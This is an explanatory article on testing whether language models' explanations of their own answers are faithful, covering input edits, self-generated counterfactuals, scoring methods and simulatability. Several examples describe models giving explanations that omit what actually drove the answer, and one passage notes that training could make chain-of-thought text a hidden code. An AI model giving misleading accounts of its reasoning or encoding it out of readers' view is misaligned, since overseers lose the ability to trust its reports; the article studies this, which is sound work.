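# Testing language models' explanations of their own reasoning by intervention

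## What a self-explanation claims and what would show it false

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why or how it gave an answer. Models give these accounts when asked, and the accounts usually read well, but the reasons in them may have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers therefore test self-explanations by intervention. They change one thing (a fact in the question, a hint planted in the prompt, a sentence of the model's written reasoning, or the numbers the model computes internally) and check whether the explanation fits the result.

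Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models short descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain not typical of angina, a flat ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace), and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. Suppose a model answers yes and gives the chest pain and the ST segment as its reasons. A tester can then change only his age, to between 30 and 40, and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes to no, age affected the answer and the explanation left it out.

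The test requires no knowledge of cardiology, because a model can be wrong about whether the man is ill and still correctly explain how it reached its answer.

### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list at each position and mixes in information from earlier positions. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

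Researchers can read activations, and they can also overwrite them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, built a list of numbers v for a concept such as bread by taking the activations on prompts about the concept and subtracting the activations on neutral prompts. They then added v to the activations h at a chosen layer ℓ, with a strength α:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α · v

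Models altered this way tend to talk about the added concept. Such operations let a researcher find out what an answer depends on without changing the prompt.

Nothing in the process keeps a log of which activations mattered for which word. When a user asks for reasons, the model produces them token by token like any other text, and it makes a large difference whether they come before the answer or after it. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody asks for once the answer is there. Write x for the question, y for the answer, r for the chain of thought and z for the post-hoc explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders like this, where "~" means "drawn from the model's probabilities" and the bar means "given":

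- Post-hoc explanation: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- Chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

A post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer came first. The model generates the explanation from the answer it has already given, and if it had answered no, the same request would most likely have produced reasons for no. A chain of thought r is already part of the text when the model computes the answer y, so it can influence y, but the formula also allows y to depend on x alone. Many current models produce a long chain of thought and then an answer with a paragraph of reasons. Evidence about the chain of thought does not automatically apply to the reasons given with the answer, or vice versa.

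*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls the faithfulness of self-explanations an open question. It argues that these explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, because models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. That premise is too strong, because while a model writes its explanation, its layers can still draw on the activations at the positions where it computed the answer. Experiments are needed to establish whether they do so and whether this produces accurate explanations. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A tester who requests the answer and explanation together on the original question therefore has to request both on the edited question too. Otherwise, a change in the answer could come from either the edit or the different request.

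### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who consider an explanation faithful insofar as it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees, and an explanation that names two of the three factors behind an answer is more faithful than one that names none. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also takes this view from Jacovi and Goldberg.

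An explanation can be accurate about the model without being plausible, and vice versa. A cardiologist would find "I said yes mainly because the patient is a man" unconvincing, but it might be exactly why the model said yes. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flaw in the argument.

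Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that a change of prompt made models' explanations match human judgment better but describe the models less accurately. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to flip their own classification of it, then ran the edited text back through the same model. When the prompt first had the model pick out the key evidence for its answer, the edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they flipped the answer less often.

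People misreport causes too. Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) asked 52 passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The passers-by preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people tend to name a cause that seems likely, without observing the real one, though they conceded that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people's reports shouldn't be tested against the causes of a decision process, and that the stocking study isn't evidence against their access to the process itself.

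### Three questions inside "faithful"

Does the explanation match the model's behaviour? A tester answers this by changing the input and watching the output, as with the patient's age.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a self-explanation matches the model's internal computation, since two quite different computations may agree on every input anyone tries. To test for a match, the tester has to read or alter the model's activations.

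Only with a chain of thought can a tester check whether the written reasoning itself caused the answer. The tester edits or deletes part of the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes accordingly.

Siegel and colleagues call an explanation's fit with the decision process "explanatory" faithfulness, and they measure it by editing inputs. What they call "causal" faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning. Critics reply that editing inputs can establish only self-consistency, meaning that what a model says about its behaviour agrees with what it then does.

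They give two reasons for measuring separately how much the answer depends on the written steps. First, a capable model may solve an easy problem without any written steps, so deleting them changes nothing, even though they may correctly describe which facts counted. Second, the answer may depend heavily on the written text even though the words don't carry their ordinary meaning, because the model's usage has drifted from human usage or because training has produced a hidden code. A reader would then learn little from the text about why the model gave that answer.

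Sun and collaborators trained models to score better on one test of faithfulness, then measured their scores on others. Some of these tests edit the chain of thought, and another removes the knowledge behind a written step from the model's weights. Gains on one text-editing test did not consistently carry over to other text-editing tests, and transfer between the two families was uneven. This is some evidence that the tests measure different things in practice, so saying that a model's explanations are "72% faithful" is close to meaningless without naming the test.

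### Four kinds of claim

Explanations mostly make claims of a few recognisable kinds, and each kind makes a prediction that an intervention can check.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| "F mattered" | Changing F shifts the answer, or at least its probability, in the stated direction | Replace F in the input and hold the rest fixed, or alter the activations that carry F |
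| Silence about G | Changing G leaves the answer roughly where it was | Replace G and hold the rest fixed |
| "I would have answered otherwise if …" | The input with that edit gets the other answer | Submit the edited input in a fresh conversation |
| "I followed procedure P" | P predicts the model's answers on new inputs, and the answer depends on P's intermediate results | Try inputs on which P and its rivals disagree; alter an intermediate result in the written reasoning or in the activations |

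An explanation can claim that some factor F mattered to the answer. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to say whether this contradicted the statement that the horses were scrawny. It gave "contradiction" a probability of 23.6% and "neutral" 75.0%. When the word "joyous" was inserted before "horses", the probability of "contradiction" rose to 94.4%, and the model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, since a scrawny horse can be joyous, but the explanation did name the word that changed the answer.

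The effect of such an edit needs to be compared with the effect of rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. If changing the patient's age changes the answer in 20% of runs and rewording the sentence about his age changes it in 18%, the age has very little effect. Deleting F is riskier than replacing it, because the model may respond to an incomplete description by refusing or by answering from general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues avoided incomplete descriptions by using real medical records of patients who differed from the original in one or two attributes.

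**Silence about G.** It is debatable whether leaving out G amounts to a claim. No explanation of readable length lists everything the answer depended on, and nobody expects a model to mention that it relied on the question being in English. But Siegel and colleagues observe that an explanation that repeats the whole input never omits a cause, yet is useless. An explanation is informative only if it leaves out what did not matter. A reasonable rule is to count the omission of G against an explanation when G affects the answer about as much as the factors the explanation names.

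By that rule, an explanation in one case from Mayne and colleagues is bad. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Gender, which the explanation never mentioned, had changed the answer, and the principle it did mention gave the wrong prediction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The experimenters took only one output per question, so chance may have contributed to either model's change of answer. Repeated runs of both versions would show how much.

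**"I would have answered otherwise if …"** This is the most directly testable of the four claims, because the explanation specifies which input to test. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk for heart disease. Asked what would have changed its answer, the model might give a pressure of 110. The tester then submits the same case with a pressure of 110, in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't bias the new one.

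The experimenters built three small datasets (incomes, house prices, heart disease) that contained every combination of two to four attributes, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases each. They ran each of seven models on every case, so they knew exactly where its answers switched. When they asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, told to edit a house so that it would count as worth more than $1.5 million, replied in 46% of cases with the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. It is true that o3 would have answered differently for that house, but this gives a reader almost no information about where its answer switches. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models mostly made changes that were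 too small. On the income data, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

The 2025 experiments showed no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the share of edits that flipped the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Differences between the studies make these results less contradictory. The smallest model Kalyvas and colleagues tested had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 27 billion in the 2025 experiments, so much of the improvement may occur among the smallest models. Kalyvas and colleagues also used film reviews and sentence pairs, for which nobody can list every possible edit, and their flip rate counts an edit as a full success even if it goes further than needed to flip the answer.

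**"I followed procedure P."** A stated procedure can be tested by its predictions for other inputs, and the principle of inaction failed this test when the genders were swapped. Often, though, rival procedures give the same answer on every input. Carrying the one and recalling a memorised sum both turn 36 + 59 into 95, so a correct answer can't show which the model used. The tester then has to look for the intermediate results that P requires. Anthropic researchers did this for one of their models on this sum and found a method unlike the schoolbook carrying that the model described. If the procedure is written out in a chain of thought, the tester can also change a written intermediate result and see whether the answer changes to match. This shows whether the model used the written step, but not how it got from one step to the next.

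### When two causes hide each other

All four tests have a blind spot where an answer has more than one sufficient cause. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Suppose a model says yes to heart disease whenever the patient is over 60 or has a flat ST segment, and the patient in question is 70 with a flat ST segment:

| Version of the patient | Over 60 | Flat ST segment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
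| As described | yes | yes | heart disease |
| Age changed | no | yes | heart disease |
| ST segment changed | yes | no | heart disease |
| Both changed | no | no | no heart disease |

A tester who changes age and the ST segment one at a time sees no effect from either and concludes that neither mattered. An explanation that correctly names both then fails the test twice, while one that credits the patient's cholesterol instead passes because it mentions neither. Only the last row shows that age and the ST segment did matter.

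If the answer stays the same after a single edit, that is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that F mattered, since something else may have kept it the same. A changed answer is strong evidence that the model relied on whatever the edit changed, once the tester has ruled out chance and clumsy wording. To find causes that single edits miss, the tester can also change suspected causes together, but the number of tests grows quickly. The full description of the man with chest pain lists nine attributes, which allow nine single changes, 36 pairs, and 511 combinations in all, even if each attribute has only two values.

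The same thing happens inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a minimal case in which two internal components, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either one still delivers the right output when the other is switched off (set to 0). The explanations "A did it", "B did it" and "both did it" all reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, and a preference for the simplest one leaves a tie between A and B. Forcing a component on when the input is 0 breaks the tie. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which "B did it" fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A did it" in the same way, leaving only "both did it".

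The example is easy because its designer knows where the two paths are. In a large network, redundant paths may operate on some inputs and not on others, and nobody yet has a general way to find interventions that would separate them.

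## Editing the input and checking what the explanation names

To check whether an explanation names what mattered, a tester needs only to be able to prompt the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Submit the original input and record the answer, with the probability of each possible answer if the provider makes these available.
2. Insert or replace one element, such as a word, and keep the rest of the prompt identical.
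3. Submit the edited input in a fresh conversation and record the new answer and the new explanation.
4. Check whether the new explanation names the element.

The tester inserts an element into the input and reads the model's explanation for the edited version, since the original didn't contain that element. If the answer changed and the explanation doesn't mention the element, the explanation fails. One pair of inputs reveals little about a model, so testers run many pairs and combine the results into a score. The choice of score matters because two sensible scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

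### Counting flipped answers

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure as the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained T5-base, a very small model by today's standards, to answer questions and explain its answers. In one example, the model had to judge how a description of a musician in a black suit related to the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither implied nor contradicted the statement. When the experimenters changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the statement, the model changed its answer to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

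Into each input, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs from a lexical database, as well as words from an editor model they had trained to write insertions that change the answer. An input counted against the model if any insertion changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. The highest rates across four training set-ups were 37% on sentence pairs like the one about the suit, 52% on choosing which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

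These percentages depend partly on how many insertions the experimenters tried per input, since trying more can only increase the number of failures found. They also depend on the type of word inserted. In one set-up, the explanations left out 60% of the random words that flipped an answer but only 46% of the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were rarer in the model's training data.

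The test's weakness is that it counts only edits that flip the answer. Siegel and colleagues give the case of an edit that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, which is a flip if there are two possible answers. An edit that raises it from 1% to 49% is not a flip, although it changes the probability 24 times as much. The test also ignores edits that have no effect, so an explanation can mention them without lowering its score. Training a model on this score might therefore produce explanations that simply repeat the input.

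### Correlating the shift with the mention

To fix both problems, Siegel and colleagues proposed the correlational counterfactual test in 2024. They measure the effect of each edit by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x. The distance is 0 if the edit leaves every probability unchanged and 1 if it moves all the probability to answers that had none before. The factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts each shift in probability twice, as a loss for one answer and a gain for another. Inserting "joyous" into the sentence about the horses lowered the probability of "neutral" by 70.1 percentage points, raised that of "contradiction" by 70.8, and left that of "entailment" unchanged, so the distance is ½ × (0.701 + 0.708 + 0) ≈ 0.70.

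The score is the correlation, over many edits, between this distance and whether the explanation names the edit. Since a mention is simply yes or no, the correlation reduces to

r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where m₁ is the average shift for edits that the explanations name, m₀ is the average for edits they leave out, s is the standard deviation of all the shifts, and p is the share of edits named. Suppose a tester makes four edits, of which the first two flip the answer, and compares three models whose answers shift identically:

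| Edit | Shift (TVD) | Answer flips | Model A names it | Model B names it | Model C names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.40 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.02 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Flips named** | | | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **Correlation** | | | 0.24 | 0.96 | undefined |

Model A's explanations mention one edit that caused a large shift and one that caused a negligible shift. The average shift is 0.325 for the edits they mention and 0.21 for the others, so a mention carries little information and the correlation is about 0.24. Model B's explanations mention exactly the edits that mattered, with average shifts of 0.50 for those edits and 0.035 for the others, and the correlation is about 0.96. Model C's explanations mention every edit, so its correlation is undefined. It still ties with Model B at 100% on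 the flip-only test, even though its explanations don't indicate which edits mattered.

The original experiments produced a result similar to model C. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers after giving them, its explanations left out 24.1% of the answer-flipping words on multiple-choice commonsense questions and 29.3% on sentence pairs, so the commonsense explanations did better on the flip-only score. The correlations reversed that order, at 0.083 for the commonsense questions and 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they named most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

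Correlation has a flaw of its own, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, showed. Random insertions seldom matter. On the task of spotting the sentence that defies common sense, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. The effect of this is easiest to see in a simplified score that records only whether the answer flipped. Let h be the share of answer-flipping edits that the explanations name, f the share of other edits that they name, and k the number of flipping edits divided by the number of others. The correlation is then

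φ = √k × (h − f) / √((hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f))

The tester's choice of edits can change which explanations score higher, even when the explanations stay the same. In a hypothetical example, detailed explanations name 90% of the edits that flip the answer and 30% of those that don't, while terse explanations name 50% and 5%. If half of all edits flip the answer, the detailed explanations score higher, at 0.61 against 0.50. If only 1.4% do, the terse explanations score higher, at 0.23 against 0.15.

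The 2025 paper therefore treats a mention as a guess that the edit flipped the answer. The experimenters ask for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot h against f for each. The score is the area under the outer edge of these points, and it runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. It does not depend on how often edits change the answer. It also doesn't require answer probabilities, so it works on closed models. Across 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, this score and the two older ones rose with accuracy on the task, and larger models did better within each family.

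All these scores depend on whether a word appears in the explanation, so "the colour is irrelevant" counts as naming the colour. Mayne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers.

### Choosing the edit

Inserting a random adjective before a random noun often produces nonsense, and a model's reaction to nonsense may have little to do with how it handles normal text. In 2024 Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the insertions were and kept the top 20%. For the 2025 paper they looked through such a selection and found that many insertions were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead used a GPT model to write 20 insertions per input, so that the edited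 sentences would make sense.

A natural edit can still be hard to interpret. Experimenters gave Qwen 2.5 72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Under the test's rule, this second explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

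But it isn't clear what about "greyish" mattered. If "large" or "quiet" in the same place has the same effect, the colour played no part, and an explanation that cited it would be misleading. A tester can check this by trying several other adjectives there. The new word may also have made the model rely more on the sweeping, in which case the explanation is partly right. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2023 but still wanted explanations to name the inserted word, because adding it changed the answer. They guessed, without testing it, that such cases are rare.

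Editing whole concepts avoids some of this. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or occupation, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed. The experimenters estimate how much each concept affects the answers and how often the explanations present it as influential, then correlate the two. This correlation is closer to what a reader wants to know than a score based on random adverbs, but it depends on how well the second model writes the edits.

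*LIBERTy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt those edits. Language models, like people, tend to change as few words as possible, so their edits agree with human ones and score well when human edits are the standard. The same edits score badly when compared with examples generated from a known causal process. Suppose an edit changes a job applicant's age from 50 to 25 but leaves 25 years of work experience. The applicant is now impossible. If the edit also removes the experience, either change could be responsible for a different answer. The right edit depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the model used the stated age, the tester should change only the age, perhaps to 45 so that the applicant stays possible. To test how the model would treat a typical younger applicant, the tester should change the experience too.

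An edit can unintentionally change several things at once. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked Llama 2 70B whether a candidate suited a senior software job, and it answered no. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer to yes, it replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS", and in a new session it did answer yes to the edited résumé. The subject of the degree was probably the problem, but the edit also changed "Bachelor" to "BSc". Testing "Bachelor in CS" and "BSc in Biology" separately would show which change affected the answer.

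### Removing the words that the explanation names

An explanation can also be a list of words without which the model could not have answered. Madsen and colleagues asked a model for such lists, replaced every listed word with "[REDACTED]", and gave it the redacted text in a new session. The prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, which the model should now give if the list was right. In a variant, the model did the redacting itself.

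The kind of explanation that passed most often depended on the model and the task. On film reviews, requested edits passed most often for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B, and the model's own redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's lists did well on only two of the four datasets. These models are long out of date, but *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reuses the prompts. In that paper, the text the model reads and edits is itself a step-by-step explanation.

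A model can pass this check by redacting the entire review. Madsen and colleagues did not see models do this, but they put no limit on the amount of redaction. A failure is ambiguous, because the explanation may have listed the wrong words or the model may guess a sentiment for any text. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is gone. As a control, the tester can redact an equal number of words that the explanation did not list. If the model answers "unknown" just as often, the result is due to the gaps in the text rather than the choice of words.

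Atanasova and colleagues did the opposite and kept only the reasons given in the explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the answer, an input built from them should produce it again. Their model had answered "neutral" on one pair of sentences and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The experimenters turned this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model answered "entailment". On the commonsense sentences, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this way, depending on the training set-up. The method needs explanations with a predictable form, and the experimenters could not find a way to apply it to their multiple-choice questions.

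### Asking the model for the edit

In the reverse test, the model proposes the edit that would change its answer, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual explanation. In 2025 experiments on incomes, house prices and heart disease, Mayne and colleagues checked whether each proposed edit was valid and minimal. An edit is valid if the model gives the other answer for the edited case in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no case closer to the original would also have got that answer.

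To say what is closer, they used Gower's distance. For numerical attributes, this divides the change in each attribute by that attribute's range and averages the results. Houses in the data had one to five bedrooms and three other attributes, so adding one bedroom is a distance of ¼ ÷ 4 ≈ 0.06. With every answer already on record, the experimenters could compute

excess distance = distance to the proposed case − distance to the nearest case that flips the answer

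When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, o3 overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. An overshoot of 0.50 is half the greatest distance between any two cases in the data. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, only around 40% of the proposals worked, but those overshot by 0.02 or less. Across all seven models and three datasets, the share of proposals that hit a nearest case exactly rose from 2.9% to 14.9%.

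The failed edits do not seem to result from answers too unstable to have a fixed boundary. When the experimenters reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the edits that had failed still failed in every version. The reasoning models also seemed able to compute the distance, since they picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open reasoning model, the experimenters found no reasoning about how the model itself would judge the edited house. It often wrote as if some other model, which it could not consult, would make the judgment. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised the share of working edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

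Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the reverse test on seven open models and six datasets, including school mathematics problems. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of sweets, adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds go in, and a last addition doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, instead of 3.5 pounds, which gives 25. When given the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

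On these problems, between 0% and 13% of the edits produced the requested answer in a fresh conversation, depending on the model. On film reviews, the range was 42% to 99%. Mathematics is a hard test because the edit has to produce one particular number, and the experimenters had the models answer without writing out any steps. Many of the failures may therefore be arithmetic errors, which are weak evidence about whether a model can predict its own behaviour.

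In the same experiments, using a fresh conversation made a large difference. Gemma 2 27B gave the requested number in 85% of cases when the original question and the request for an edit stayed in the conversation, compared with 6% in a fresh one. It may have been copying the target from a few lines earlier. But on film reviews, keeping the earlier exchange lowered DeepSeek-R1 32B's success rate from 92% to 54%.

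*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) finds edits that work simply by sampling many candidates with increased randomness, submitting each one to the model, and keeping those that flip the answer. If 36% of edits work and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. A user can rely on the surviving edits because they have been shown to change the model's answer. They are not evidence that the model could predict which edits would do so, because they were selected by testing.

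### Asking what a missing image would change

With models that take both text and images, experimenters can make a cruder edit by withholding one of the two completely. They don't have to decide which words to change, and no sentence becomes unnatural. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The model might get only the summary, for example, and name the genres. In the same reply, it stated what it would answer if it also had the poster, and whether the summary was sufficient. The experimenters then gave it both and compared its new answer with what it had stated.

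| Task | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|
| Film genres from plot summary and poster | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, given as text and as a drawing | 34.4% |
| Driving questions from two sets of camera views | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, given as a formula and as a plot | 7.4% |

The models' median predicted rate of change never exceeded 9.6% and was 0% on the network and function problems. In 78 of the 80 settings (combinations of model, task and withheld input), more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The models were wrong even on the network and function problems, because they did not treat the text and the image alike. Predicting no change is reasonable for those problems, since both forms carry the same information.

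Several features of the design affect the size of the gap. A film's genres count as changed if even one is added or removed, which helps to explain the 70.1%. The prompt for the answer with one input also asked for the self-report, while the prompt for the answer with both inputs did not, which may account for some of the changes. The self-report prompt also told models they could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Javadov and colleagues tested four other wordings on two of the models. When they dropped that instruction, the median predicted rate on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. More answers still changed than the models predicted in 52 of the 64 settings with alternative wordings, so the tendency to underpredict changes looks real, but its size depends a good deal on the prompt.

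The experimenters also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with each one alone. For films, the models' replies implied in 48.8% of cases that the plot summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. The true figure was 25.5%. In 38% of cases neither input alone reproduced the answer, but the models' replies implied this in only 14.3%.

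### Whether such tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. They say these tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020: two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way, a model gives similar answers to similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly, and the parts of an input contribute independently. Language models violate all three, because their answers change between runs and after trivial rewording, and a model may ignore the input altogether.

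Better controls would address much of this. Siegel and colleagues always take the model's most probable output, which removes the randomness, and the 50 versions of the income question check the effect of rewording. The counterfactual test assumes only that if changing one thing changes the answer, and chance is ruled out, the answer depended on that thing, so it doesn't need the stronger assumption about two models. Independence is a more serious problem, because single edits miss a cause whenever another cause is enough to produce the same answer.

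Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that machine-written edits may contain patterns a model can exploit, since models tend to favour their own text. This matters most for the reverse test, where the model judges its own edit. A tester could have a person or another model paraphrase the edited input and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that all these tests measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with its other outputs. A model might produce its answers and its explanations through different internal pathways, and the two could still agree on every edit. Agreement is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks.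 The tests gave widely different results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every test measures faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. A word's contribution is its Shapley value, roughly the average change in the output's probability when the word is added to a selection of the other words. If "scrawny" contributes heavily to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, the score falls. They present CC-SHAP as a small step towards examining the model's internals, but still class it as a measure of self-consistency. It requires no specially written edits, but computing it involves running the model on inputs with many words masked, so the worry about incomplete inputs applies here too.

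Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that an edit reveals something about the real process. If inserting "joyous" changes the probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and we can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They added that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One well-known method was designed to detect from a model's activations whether the model took a statement to be true, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features. Javadov and colleagues accept the narrower description, call their criterion "behavioral faithfulness", and make no claim about internal computation.

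Editing the input can test explanations that claim the answer depends on something in the input. "The chest pain mattered" and "I would have said no at a pressure of 110" both describe how the answer varies with the input. Editing the input can't test "I followed procedure P" when a rival procedure would give the same answers. A high score also can't show that the model used any information about its own computation when it wrote the explanation.

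Siegel and colleagues' 2025 results give a reason for caution on this last point. Some of their models had not been trained to follow instructions and only imitated examples of human-written explanations. Overall, these models' explanations scored about as well as those of instruction-trained models, better on one dataset and worse on another. On everyday commonsense problems, a model that reaches its answer the way a person would, and then writes what a person would write, gets the explanation right without any self-knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest using problems with several plausible ways to reach the answer, where the most human-sounding explanation may not describe the one the model used.

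## Checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model

If an explanation correctly describes how a model reached its answer, a reader should be better able to predict how the model will answer similar questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test of this for language models, called counterfactual simulatability. A good explanation should be general, meaning that a reader can infer from it how the model will respond to new inputs, and precise, meaning that those inferences are right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes when a user asks whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If the model correctly answers no, its explanation has misled the user about how it would answer.

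The 2023 test measured how well observers predicted the model's answers with its explanation, but not how well they would have done without it. This baseline matters because an observer can often guess that the model will give the same answer to a similar question.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

In their 2026 experiments, Mayne and colleagues measured both. They call the model whose explanations are under test the reference model, and they use a second model, the predictor, as the observer:

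1. Give the reference model a case, such as a patient description, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Pick a similar case from the same dataset.
3. Show the predictor the original case, the reference model's answer and the similar case, and ask what the reference model will answer for the similar case.
4. Ask again with the explanation added.
5. Submit the similar case to the reference model and score both predictions.

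The prompts presented the reference model as a doctor or an analyst, and told the predictor to follow that person's reasoning even where it disagreed. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), compares the predictor's accuracy A with and without the explanation:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 and the largest possible gain is 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means the predictor got everything right with the explanations, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made its predictions worse.

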